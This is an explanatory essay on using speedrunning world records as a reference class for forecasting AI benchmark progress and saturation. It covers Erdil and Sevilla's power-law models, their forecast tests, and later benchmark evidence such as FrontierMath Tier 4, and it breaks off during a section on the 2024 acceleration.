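# Speedrunning records as a reference class for algorithmic progress

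## What are speedrunning records, and why study them to forecast AI?

Speedrunning is the practice of finishing a video game as fast as possible. It took shape in the 1990s, when games such as the shooter *Doom* set target times for each level and let players save and share recordings of their attempts. Players have since built up long series of world records. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023), Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, fitted a statistical model to these records. They then applied a similar model to records on AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems.

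### Games, categories and leaderboards

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible under rules that its players have agreed on, often by poll. Each set of rules for a game defines a category with its own list of records. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes the most common kinds. An "any%" run only has to get from a fixed start to a fixed end, and runners exploit glitches (roughly, programming errors in the game) wherever these save time. A "100%" run also has to complete every objective. "Glitchless" categories forbid glitches, though players often disagree about what counts as one.

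Record times depend heavily on the category. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Nintendo's 1985 platform game, the any% record is 4 minutes 54.299 seconds, because warp zones let the runner skip 24 of the 32 levels. When the rules ban warps, the record is 18 minutes 49.972 seconds.

Most of these lists are on one website, speedrun.com. Runners upload footage of their runs, and volunteer moderators check it. Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) report in *We Call This Controller Skip* that the site holds over 5.4 million runs and has 2.4 million registered users. Anyone can write a program to download the records through a public interface. Erdil and Sevilla consider the world-record data quite reliable from about 2010 onwards.

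When somebody finds a glitch that makes a game trivial, speedrunning communities sometimes ban it or open a glitchless category beside the old one. The steep drop that the glitch would have caused in one series of records is then missing, or appears as the start of another series. How often records jump suddenly therefore depends partly on how players vote on these rules.

### Reference classes and power laws

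A reference class is a set of past cases, thought to be similar to the current one, whose statistics serve as a starting forecast. Someone planning a new kitchen could ask what thirty similar kitchens cost before pricing the cupboards. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory behind this method after finding that people tend to be too optimistic about their own plans. Picking the class is difficult because every case belongs to many classes, and their statistics differ.

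*On the Records* (Berdahl, Bhat et al., 2017) compared 171 series containing 5,278 records, from sprinting and horse racing to Minesweeper, supercomputers and the growth rates of laboratory bacteria. From one record to the next, improvement was slowest in sports, somewhat faster in games, faster still in the bacteria, and fastest in technology. Technology was also the only domain in which records tended to accelerate. A forecaster who classes AI with games will therefore start from a slower history of improvement than one who classes it with technology.

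Erdil and Sevilla were drawn to games because the improvements shrink roughly according to a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. In an invented game whose first record is 600 seconds, each new record might remove a share of the old time equal to 10% divided by the old record's number. The second record would then be 540 seconds and the third 513. The table compares this rule with one under which the share halves with every record.

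| Number of the record that falls (t) | Share removed under the power law | Share removed if it halves every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 0.1% | practically nothing |

In symbols, the relative improvement is 10% × t^β, where β is the decay exponent and equals −1 here. A more negative β means the improvements shrink faster. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the middle column makes a straight line, since every tenfold rise in t cuts the improvement tenfold. The right-hand column bends downward as its improvements become negligible. Under the power law, progress slows a great deal but doesn't stop. The hundredth record in this game would be about 354 seconds, and the next would still take off a third of a second.

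### Why go through games at all?

Erdil and Sevilla would rather have studied AI directly, but benchmark results are awkward to pool because they come in different units, such as points in a game, the fraction of tasks a system completes, or the number of pictures it labels correctly. The series of records are also too short to determine the shape of a curve, since even the benchmarks with the most successive records had only about 15 improvements.

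Speedruns have neither problem, since every record is a time and popular categories have dozens of records. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, presents the games as a data-rich setting for developing a model before trying it on the harder case of machine learning. Games and AI can progress at different speeds, but their progress must slow in similar enough ways for a model built on games to also forecast AI benchmarks, which the researchers could check.

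They hoped to inform two questions about AI:

- How near are benchmarks to their limits? A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the best attainable that it no longer separates one system from another. If improvements shrink in a characteristic way as a limit approaches, their present size says something about the distance left.
- How often does progress jump? The authors connect this to a debate that the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2018, between a "slow takeoff", in which AI grows more capable along a fairly continuous path, and a "hard takeoff", in which it leaps ahead. Record series at least give a base rate for leaps.

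### Sevilla's 2021 study

This use of speedruns goes back to a smaller project, *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, for which Sevilla (2021) downloaded 1,462 record runs from 22 categories of 15 games. He thought the records might help people understand scientific discovery as well as AI.

Most categories showed diminishing returns, with large early gains and ever smaller later ones. In others, the records flattened out, dropped again quickly, and flattened out once more. Sevilla called these episodes cascades and supposed that a sudden discovery, such as a new glitch, had set off each one. He guessed this from the shape of the curves and did not match the drops to particular discoveries.

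Sevilla used simple linear methods to extrapolate recent trends forward in time, but none of his forecasts beat a baseline that assumes the record won't change. That baseline is hard to beat over a few weeks because many records don't change in that time, and for those its forecast is exactly right.

In the online discussion of the study, a reader rescaled the curves so that all categories fitted on one chart, and they fell close to a common line. The horizontal axis showed record number, a record's place in its series, so the halfway point of a category with 100 records was the fiftieth record, whatever its date. Sevilla first took the axis for time, and when he redrew the chart by date, the pattern became far weaker. He then ran his regression on record number. The fit was much better, and this time his forecasts of each category's latest record beat the baseline.

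Sevilla's explanation for why record number predicts better than the date was that it tracks effort. Records accumulate when people are trying to set them, so he used record number as a proxy for the total number of attempts a community has made. The date advances by the same amount in a year when thousands of people attempt a game as in a year when nobody plays it.

This reading is plausible, but nobody had the counts to test it. Another participant asked whether one could estimate total attempts. Someone replied that speedrun.com could supply the number of submitted runs, though many runners submit only their personal bests, the site totals its statistics by game rather than by category, and its pages show only current figures. At the top level of *Super Mario Bros.*, a player may need thousands of attempts to set one new personal best.

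Another limitation, which Sevilla noticed himself, is that record number only helps predict how much the record will fall if somebody works hard enough to break it. A forecaster might also want to predict how much a given amount of extra work will lower the record.

Marathons have data on runners who didn't win, so they can show some of what a list of records leaves out. Berdahl and colleagues found that the New York course record fell 15% in the race's first five years and only another 5% over the next 40. The record doesn't reveal how the times of the top 100 finishers bunched together in the early 1980s and later spread far apart.

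### Limits on how far a time can fall

In a discussion of Sevilla's study, one reader objected that some of the diminishing returns were a product of arithmetic, because no run can take less than zero seconds. If the first record is 60 seconds and the second is 15, the second saved 45 seconds and no later record can save more than 15. The reader proposed measuring progress by dividing the first record by the current one. In this example, the ratio rises from 1 to 4, and a one-second run would raise it to 60, so returns don't automatically diminish.

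Sevilla called the suggestions good and redrew his charts relative to each category's first run. He was a little nervous about that starting point because the first listed time may only reflect whoever first thought to submit one. Some of the new curves were S-shaped, with gains that grew before they shrank. Extrapolating the curves over time still did not beat the baseline.

A time can lose 10% again and again without ever reaching zero, so the arithmetical objection doesn't apply when gains are measured as shares of the old record, as in the table above. But a real game has a floor well above zero, and gains shrink near it whether we measure them as shares or in any other unit. In *Super Mario Bros.*, players believe that a perfect any% run would take 4 minutes 54.265 seconds. On 31 October 2026 the runner Niftski came within two frames of that time, or a thirtieth of a second, as Velasco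 reported in *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (2026). Unless someone finds a new trick, all future records in that category together can remove only about a hundredth of one percent.

The same reader also objected that speedruns improve far less than technologies do. In many of Sevilla's games, the best run was less than three times as fast as the first, which suggested that the total gain might be limited to a factor of three or four. Technologies have improved by several orders of magnitude. The reader concluded that speedruns could not be especially predictive of technical advances, and recommended curves with a built-in limit, such as the logistic. Sevilla replied that he had not yet had time to try logistic models, and did not address the broader conclusion.

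*Super Mario Bros.* has left speedrunners little room for improvement. Its earliest known speedrun, from 1999, took 9 minutes 51 seconds, and 27 years of work have roughly halved that time. Some other contests leave much more room. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* covers 47,921 entries to competitions in which people improved on one another's code. The best solution was on average 40 times better than the first on the contests' own scoring, and long periods of stasis ended in large jumps.

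How much this weakens the analogy depends on what one wants to forecast. Speedruns are a reasonable reference class for benchmarks scored from 0 to 100%, because these have a maximum score much as a game has a minimum completion time. Algorithmic progress, meaning getting the same AI performance from less computation through better methods, can span many factors of ten. Speedrun records seldom improve by more than a factor of four, so they are a poor guide to the total amount of algorithmic progress, though they may still be useful for studying the pattern of steps.

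### Discovery and execution

A different participant pointed out that a human record depends on someone discovering a faster route or trick and on someone performing it by hand, under time pressure, in one sitting. As tricks accumulate, a run becomes harder to perform, and a good one takes more attempts. Improvements could therefore shrink because ideas are running out or because players are reaching their physical limits, and the list of records doesn't show which.

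Tool-assisted speedruns offer a way to separate knowledge of a game from skill in executing it. Their makers script every input, frame by frame, and software plays the script back without error, so execution no longer affects the time. Cook and colleagues note that a human run can match the best tool-assisted one but never beat it, because anyone could copy the human's inputs into a script.

Human and tool-assisted records can improve separately. The best tool-assisted time for *Super Mario Bros.* under the rules that bind human players has been 4 minutes 54.265 seconds since 2019. The human record was still above 4 minutes 55 seconds that year, and it has fallen many times since. One of those improvements used a faster way through level 4-2 that a maker of tool-assisted runs had worked out in 2018, but no human set a record with it until 2023.

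The separation is imperfect. Tool-assisted runs of the same game had long used a glitch at the flagpole that ends a level, but players thought no human could perform it until 2016, when a glitch hunter found an easier way to trigger it. The easier method was also a discovery, but it made no difference to tool-assisted runs, which could already perform the glitch.

Discovery probably matters more than practice for AI. Once researchers publish a better training method, others can copy the code without years of practice. If so, tool-assisted records would be the closer parallel. Sevilla agreed that they were worth studying and listed a dataset of them as a possible next step, but the 2023 paper again relied on the human leaderboards.

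## How does a speedrun record improve, and can the next one be predicted?

Forecasting a record means predicting when it will next fall and by how much. Erdil and Sevilla modelled the timing and size of improvements separately and focused mostly on size.

### The data and the equation

On 14 October 2022, Erdil and Sevilla took the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com and kept every category with at least 50 world records. That left 25 categories with 1,731 records, an average of 69 each. They averaged the improvements at each record number across the categories, and the averages fell close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The spread between categories stayed about the same from early records to late ones. A single category can also show the pattern, and they give the any% category of *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild* as an example.

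Their equation for the size of an improvement is:

log log(R_t / R_{t+1}) = α + β log t + ε

- R_t is the time of record number t, so R_t / R_{t+1} is the old record divided by the new one. When a record falls from 100 seconds to 99, the ratio is 1.0101.
- The inner logarithm turns this ratio into 0.01005, which is almost exactly the share of the old time that the new record removed. The two stay close as long as improvements are small.
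- The outer logarithm turns a power law into a straight line.
- α sets the size of the first improvement, and β is the decay exponent.
- ε is random noise with the same spread at every record number. Because it acts on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies or divides the improvement instead of adding to it.

Each category has its own α and β, which the random effects model assumes are normally distributed around a shared average. The estimate for a category with few records therefore relies more heavily on the pattern shared across the other categories.

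When Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first 50 records of every category, α averaged −2.484 and β averaged −0.934. The percentages below are calculated for a category with these published averages and the published noise.

| Record that falls (t) | Median improvement | Range that should hold 95% of improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% to 49% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% to 8% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 0.03% to 1.7% |

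For a one-hour record, the median improvements would be nearly five minutes, 35 seconds and 8 seconds. The power law describes the typical size of an improvement, but individual improvements vary widely around it, and one at the tenth record can easily be larger than one at the first.

Categories differ much more in the size of their first improvements, set by α, than in how their improvements shrink, set by β. One standard deviation either side of the average α gives a median first improvement of about 5% or 13%, while β has a standard deviation of only about 0.09.

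### Predicting the size of the next improvement

A curve fitted to fifty records will pass close to them. To test forecasts, Erdil and Sevilla refitted the model to only the first 10 records of each category and used it to predict the size of all 1,481 later improvements. They compared the results with the no-change baseline that Sevilla had used.

They scored the forecasts by L1 error, which is the average size of a miss, and L2 error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Because of the squaring, a few large misses can dominate the L2 error. Failing to foresee one drop of 50% counts as much as missing 2,500 drops of 1%. The model's L1 error was 0.591%, about 23% lower than the baseline's 0.768%. Its L2 error was 3.203%, only about 4% lower than the baseline's 3.332%.

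The gap in L2 error between the model and the baseline is small because no method predicted the few largest drops. It is still highly significant (p = 10⁻⁵) because both have large errors on the same forecasts. Erdil and Sevilla repeatedly drew random samples from the 1,481 forecasts and compared the two errors within each sample. A sample with several huge drops raises both errors, but the model's is still slightly smaller. They write that the model beats the baseline in almost every case, but the paper doesn't give the share, and one caption has the placeholder "X%" instead of a number.

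Winning almost every case is easier than it sounds, because the test covers only moments when a record fell. The baseline's forecast of zero improvement is therefore always wrong, and any positive forecast less than twice the true improvement comes closer. The baseline's L1 error of 0.768% is the average improvement.

The model's forecasts also tended to be low and seldom overshot. The first ten records gave an average β of −1.297, much steeper than the −0.934 from fifty records. By the fiftieth record, the steeper curve gives a median improvement of 0.08%, while the longer fit gives 0.2%. Improvements shrank more slowly than the early records suggested, and a single straight line doesn't quite describe the whole series.

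A stronger baseline was an exponential moving average, which predicts the next improvement from the previous ones and gives the most recent the most weight. It could use every record up to the forecast, and Erdil and Sevilla chose its weights in hindsight to minimize its error. Its L2 error was 3.319% and its L1 error was 0.678%. The random effects model had lower errors on both measures with only ten records per category, but the difference in L2 error is not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

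The model's lead over the moving average is almost as large as its lead over the baseline, so its size doesn't explain why it is uncertain. The uncertainty probably arises because the moving average shifts after every record. Just after a large drop, it predicts another large one, so its errors are less closely correlated with the model's than the baseline's are, and the difference between its errors and the model's varies more from sample to sample.

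The random effects model gains most from pooling categories when each has only a short history. Ten records give nine improvements, and with that much noise, a β estimated from one category alone would have a standard error of about 0.44, which is more than the true spread of β between categories (about 0.33, as estimated by the same fit). Erdil and Sevilla also tested the equation on one category at a time (a fixed effects model) and repeated the comparison from several starting points. The table gives the L2 errors.

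| Forecasts start after record | No change | Random effects | One category at a time | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.546% | 3.285% | 3.538% | 3.790% |
| 5 | 3.314% | 3.163% | 3.173% | 3.447% |
| 10 | 3.332% | 3.203% | 3.221% | 3.319% |
| 20 | 1.346% | 1.224% | 1.225% | 1.268% |
| 30 | 1.357% | 1.272% | 1.252% | 1.281% |

After three records, the moving average does worse than predicting no change, and a curve fitted to one category barely beats it. Pooling data across categories helps a lot at this point, but makes almost no difference after 20 records, and after 30 the single-category curve is slightly better. Forecasters should therefore use data from other series when a series is young, and can mostly rely on its own history once it is long.

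All the errors fall by more than half between the rows for 10 and 20. The row for 20 excludes the forecasts for records 11 to 20. Judging by the no-change column, these 250 forecasts produced about 86% of the squared error in the main test, so the headline L2 comparison depends mostly on a few large drops early in the series.

### Predicting the record on a given date

A forecast for a particular date also needs a model of how long records last. Erdil and Sevilla used

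log(T_{t+1} − T_t) = ζ + γt + ε

where T_t is the date of record number t, ζ sets the typical wait at the start, and γ describes how waits change. If γ is positive, each wait is typically longer than the last by a constant factor. They fitted this equation to one category at a time, using at least 15 records.

When γ was positive, they drew simulated waits from the fitted equation. Otherwise they drew at random from the category's past waits, because extrapolating a negative γ would mean that records arrive ever faster, which they did not believe would happen.

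They combined the simulated waits with improvements from the category's own power-law curve to produce possible paths for the record over the next eight weeks. They repeated this from each record from the 15th to the 45th in every category, for a total of 775 starting points. The forecasts had an L2 error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for the no-change baseline (p < 10⁻⁶). Sevilla's 2021 extrapolations had failed to beat that baseline.

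This test is fairer than the test of sizes because here the no-change forecast can be right. The model's error was still a fifth lower than that forecast's. This result is also more useful to a practical forecaster, who doesn't know in advance that a record is about to fall.

The test is biased because every forecast starts on a day when somebody has just set a record. If records come in bursts, another one is more likely then than on an ordinary day. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found such bursts in all nine domains they studied, which include AI benchmarks and Formula 1 but no video games. The more attempts had already failed to beat a record, the more additional attempts it usually took to beat it. A forecast that starts on an arbitrary date will often fall in a long lull, when predicting no change works well.

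The eight-week windows also overlap. If four records fall within two months, the same drop counts in several forecasts. The 775 forecasts therefore contain less evidence than 775 independent ones would, and the very small p-value probably overstates how certain the result is.

### Why records are not just lucky draws

In a simple theory of records, every attempt is a random draw from one fixed distribution of times, and the record is the fastest time drawn so far. Economists have modeled productivity growth in roughly the same way, treating research as random draws of new ideas.

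Krug's *Records in a changing world* reviews the theory's strong predictions. Each of n draws is equally likely to be the best, so the latest has a 1/n chance of being a record, whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected number of records in n draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is about ln n + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula predicts too few records, since every category that Erdil and Sevilla studied has at least 50. *Super Mario 64* had the most runs of any game on speedrun.com in June 2025, with 49,013, according to Guinness World Records' *Most speedrun videogame*. If all of these had been draws in a single category, the formula would give about 11 records. If players had also made a million failed attempts for every submitted run, it would give about 25. Players would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to expect 50 records.

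The theory also predicts that, over many records, the wait for the next one grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, each time. Erdil and Sevilla illustrate this with a record in the top 10% of the distribution, which takes about 10 more draws to beat. The new record will on average be around the top 5%, so the next one takes about 20 draws. The exact factor is larger than the two in this example because some new records land far beyond the average and are then extremely hard to beat.

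If players made attempts at a constant rate, and one record in a category came a week after the previous one, the wait between the ninth and tenth records after it would be about 22,000 weeks, or more than 400 years. In the speedrunning data, the waits between records stay about the same or lengthen slowly. Erdil and Sevilla thought the mismatch was so obvious that they did not run a statistical test.

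The timing of the improvements rules out the theory that run times come from a fixed distribution, but their sizes alone would not. Erdil and Sevilla show that a fixed distribution can produce a power law with β = −1, very near their estimate, if the logarithms of the times follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values.

Letting the number of attempts per month grow with the number of players does not repair the model. The expected number of records depends on the total number of draws, however they are spread over time, so a surge of players cannot turn 11 records into 50. Krug describes a similar failure in athletics. Yang estimated that the population of possible competitors grew by about 8% between Olympics. With that growth alone, a record would eventually fall at only about one Games in fourteen, but Olympic records fall much more often.

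The economist Charles Jones proposed a different fix, which supposes that people combine ingredients into recipes. N ingredients allow 2^N combinations, so the effective number of draws grows very quickly even if the number of people does not, and the waits between records stay steady. Erdil and Sevilla object that anyone free to choose both the distribution and the rate of drawing can reproduce any series of records, so the model explains very little.

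A more natural explanation is that the distribution improves because people build on the current record. Berdahl and colleagues simulated draws from a fixed distribution, and the results resembled almost none of their 171 series. Yin and Wang had data on 6.8 million attempts, including failed ones, so they could count draws directly instead of guessing from dates. In all nine domains, the number of records grew faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts, but less than in proportion to attempts.

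To explain this, they propose a model in which a solution has many components. An attempt either starts afresh with new random values for every component or changes one component of the best solution so far. A successful change moves the search on to another component, which may still have easy gains, so other records tend to follow soon after the first. When the easy gains run out, there is a long stall.

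Speedrunning looks much like this, because footage of the record is public and a runner can copy its route and try to improve one section. Yin and Wang found that participants in programming contests set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading entry as when they could not. However, nobody has fitted this model to speedruns, and doing so would require counts of attempts, which speedrun.com lacks.

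### Long series and sudden breaks

By requiring 50 records, Erdil and Sevilla selected categories that had kept improving. A category that stalled after twelve records is not in the data. The forecasts made after the tenth record therefore all concern categories that went on to have at least forty more, which nobody could have known at the time. The eight-week test has the same problem. It stops at record 45, so more records were certain to follow every forecast, which puts the baseline at a disadvantage.

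Erdil and Sevilla repeated the analysis with 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games, and the results did not change significantly. The pattern is therefore less likely to be limited to the most famous games. But they kept the threshold of 50 records, so the check doesn't cover categories that stalled early. For a new category, the model probably predicts the size of any next improvement reasonably well but overestimates the chance that there will be one.

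The model also leaves out sudden breaks in trend, when slow progress switches to a faster pace, as in Sevilla's cascades. The equation cannot represent these breaks because its typical improvement only shrinks and the noise at one record does not affect the next.

Erdil and Sevilla tried hidden Markov models, which assume that a series moves between unobserved states, such as a slow phase and a fast one. These did no better than a simple regression. When fitted properly, the models tended to lose their randomness, and their performance depended heavily on the assumed rule for moving between states.

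Only a few of the 25 categories showed any break, and none clearly showed two. That is too few to estimate how often breaks come or how long their effects last, let alone to predict one. The racing game *TrackMania* may offer more data. A reader recommended it in the discussion of *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning*, and it has over 15 years of records on dozens of tracks, with both small improvements and breakthrough exploits.

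## What did the same model say about AI benchmarks, and has it held?

Erdil and Sevilla took their AI records up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers. They kept benchmarks scored by accuracy, precision or error rate, all of which run from 0 to 100%. This left 435 benchmarks with 1,552 improvements. They fitted the model to the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements. These averaged about five improvements and none had more than 13, far fewer than the speedrun categories.

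### From times to error rates

The speedrun equation compares the old record with the new one as a ratio. For benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla measured each improvement as a fall in the log-odds of an error, which for an error rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the model can never forecast an error rate below 0 or above 100%. The rest of the equation is the same:

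log(L_t − L_{t+1}) = α + β log t + ε

Here L_t is the log-odds of an error at record number t. The average α was −1.545, so the typical first improvement is e^−1.545, or 0.213 units. An error rate of 20% has log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. Subtracting 0.213 gives −1.600, which corresponds to an error rate of 16.8%. The same step would lower an error rate from 50% to 44.7%, or from 2% to 1.6%.

The average β was −0.573. The typical second improvement is therefore 0.143 units and the tenth 0.057.

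To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement in each benchmark, fitted the equation to the earlier improvements and forecast the hidden one. The model's L2 error was 16.93%, compared with 24.04% for a forecast of no change, and its L1 error was 10.61%, compared with 16.9%. The series were too short for a good moving average, so the no-change forecast was the only simple baseline. As in the speedrun test of improvement sizes, that baseline was bound to be wrong because the hidden result was always an improvement.

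They also tried exponential decay, in which each improvement is smaller than the last by a constant factor. Its L2 error was 17.3%, too close to the power law's for them to say which shape is right. This is unsurprising with so few records per benchmark. The first four median improvements under the power law are 0.213, 0.143, 0.114 and 0.096 units. An exponential curve through the first and last of these gives 0.164 and 0.126 for the middle two. These differences are small compared with the noise, which commonly multiplies or divides an improvement by almost three.

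The two curves diverge over a long series of improvements. If every improvement had its median size, a 20% error rate would fall towards zero under the power law, but would never drop below about 9% under that exponential curve. The paper's conclusion about saturation assumes the power law.

### Why β = −1 is the dividing line

When β is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that their sum approaches a fixed total, and the record approaches a floor above zero. When β is −1 or higher, the sum grows without limit and the record tends to zero, though perhaps extremely slowly.

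The benchmark β is −0.573 (95% confidence interval −0.69 to −0.46), well above −1. Erdil and Sevilla suspected that most benchmarks have an irreducible loss above zero, the lowest error rate that any system could reach, for example because some of the test's answers are wrong. Improvements should shrink much faster near that limit. Erdil and Sevilla saw no sign of this, so they inferred that benchmarks were generally far from their limits and expected the pattern to change later.

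The paper's own speedrun results are a reason to doubt that short series can show this. The first 10 records of each category gave a β of −1.297, which by the paper's formula means the typical record would never fall below about 64% of the first time. The first 50 records gave −0.934, which implies no floor at all. The curve fitted to 50 records drops below that 64% level after roughly a hundred records. But it is still at about 15% of the first time after a million records, so a record with no floor in the model may never get near zero in practice.

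The speedrun and benchmark exponents also use different scales: the speedrun exponent uses the logarithm of the ratio between old and new values, and the benchmark exponent uses log-odds. The two scales give almost the same result at low error rates but differ a lot at high ones. For example, going from 90% to 80% is a fall of 0.81 in log-odds, but only 0.12 in the logarithm of the ratio. As a benchmark's error rate falls, equal steps in log-odds remove larger shares of the remaining error. The benchmark β would therefore be even closer to zero on the speedrun scale, so the difference in scale does not explain why benchmarks appeared to have weaker diminishing returns.

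A bigger difficulty is that β may not show that a benchmark is near its floor. Suppose a benchmark's error rate starts at 40%, can never fall below 5%, and closes a fifth of the remaining gap with each record. After ten improvements the error rate is 8.8%, and about nine-tenths of the possible progress has been made. A power law fitted to those ten improvements has a β of about −0.4, which by the paper's reasoning is not a sign of a floor.

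Benchmarks that have stopped improving are even harder to detect, because they add no new records, and therefore no tiny improvements, to the fit. Erdil and Sevilla also gave all benchmarks the same exponent, β, because letting it vary did not improve the forecasts. A shared exponent can't be used to distinguish nearly finished benchmarks from fresh ones.

### How quickly benchmarks have saturated

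In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) examined 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing and concluded that a large fraction had quickly moved towards near-saturation. Because their study appeared four months after the Papers with Code data end, it is the most direct challenge to the 2023 claim. Both findings can be true if the benchmarks still producing records had plenty of room for improvement while many others had run out of it.

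Benchmark saturation since then is weaker evidence against Erdil and Sevilla. A benchmark that was far from its limit in 2021 could easily have reached it by 2025, and sooner if its improvements were shrinking slowly, as they found. But anyone who took "far from saturation" to mean that benchmarks would stay useful for many years was wrong. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks now saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

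*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its statistical uncertainty. It rates 29 of them as having high or very high saturation, meaning a gap of no more than about 0.6 standard errors. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, though the trend with age was not statistically significant.

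The count of 29 is uncertain because it depends on how test size is weighted. To stop very large tests from dominating, the researchers used the square root of the number of questions, so a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. When they used the full number, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

Akhtar and colleagues' index also measures whether the top five systems can be told apart, rather than how close they are to a floor. Those systems can be indistinguishable at scores of 30% as well as 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call the 30% case stagnation, which a better kind of system may end. Testing the 2023 claim properly would require estimates of each benchmark's irreducible loss.

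### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best system scored about 5% at launch, and a page of sample problems included a warning that AI might not solve some for decades. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026). The model also solved the one problem that no earlier system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

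The table shows some of the scores in between. The 13% comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the 19% from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and the 38% from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. 量子位 gives the first score and the last three.

| System | Version of the test | Score | Log-odds of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | Original | about 5% | 2.9 |
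| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% | −1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% | −2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% | −3.7 |

The test changed while the scores rose. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave systems ten times as many tokens (the units of text that they read and write) per problem, because they were increasingly running out. A much larger revision came after OpenAI found more errors than expected. Epoch AI used two AI models to flag suspect problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. The new version, dated 12 June 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7.

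The original test therefore had what Erdil and Sevilla called an irreducible loss, and it may have been large, since 19 of the 50 problems were flawed. A benchmark's owner can lower this floor by fixing the questions, whereas a game's floor drops only when someone finds a new trick. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 of the 48 private problems. If it had solved none of the seven that Epoch AI removed, dropping them would raise its score to 44%, and each corrected problem it could solve would add more than two points. Some of the difference between 38% and 83% therefore comes from repairs to the test, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

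Leaked answers are a less likely explanation for the rise. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

The average step size from the benchmarks Erdil and Sevilla studied carries over poorly to Tier 4. The log-odds of an error on Tier 4 fell by 6.6 units in 14 months. That would take well over a hundred records at the step sizes their fit gives for an average benchmark, even allowing for occasional large steps. Many records in the 2021 data each came from a single research paper, while a Tier 4 record usually comes from a new generation of a large company's model, with changes in computation, data and algorithms all at once. Tier 4's saturation cannot show that Erdil and Sevilla misjudged the benchmarks they studied, because Tier 4 did not exist in 2021.

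The test is also too small to show whether improvements shrink near the limit. The seemingly large gap of 1.5 log-odds units between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra comes from three problems out of 41 and is less than two standard errors.

Mathematics still has hard problems, and Epoch AI already has a successor test. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests AI systems on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The systems must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored zero.

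### How often a record jumps

The 2023 claim about jumps comes from the noise in the model. The noise has a standard deviation of about one on a natural logarithmic scale, so an improvement two standard deviations above the median is e², or about 7.4, times the median size. In a normal distribution, roughly 2% of improvements would be larger than that, and about 2% of the model's actual errors were that large. Epoch AI summarised this by saying that about one improvement in fifty would be ten times larger than recent ones. With the exact published standard deviation, an improvement of at least 7.4 times the median should occur once in 31 records, and one of at least ten times the median once in 61.

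For a benchmark with a 20% error rate, a typical first improvement would lower the rate to 16.8%, and one 7.4 times as large would lower it to 4.9%. Jumps this large are rare on any one benchmark, but the 1,552 improvements in the data should include about thirty of them. The "unforeseen bursts" that Ott and colleagues reported are therefore compatible with the claim.

"Once in fifty" means once in fifty records, so the number of years it represents depends on how often records are set. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, for about a year after its release in March 2023. From February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Fifty records would take half a century at one per year, but less than seven years at one every seven weeks. More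 frequent records can therefore speed up yearly progress even if the typical improvement gets no larger.

Checking the rate of jumps would require repeating the 2023 count on newer records, comparing each with the ones before it. Tier 4 is a poor test case because its widest gap in the table spans the revision and may cover several records.

### The acceleration of 2024

Several studies have looked for a different kind of surprise, a lasting change in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues gave every AI system a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the difference between the two. The best capability score rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This fell just short of their threshold for detecting an acceleration, which was a doubling. In simulated histories with no acceleration,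 their method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

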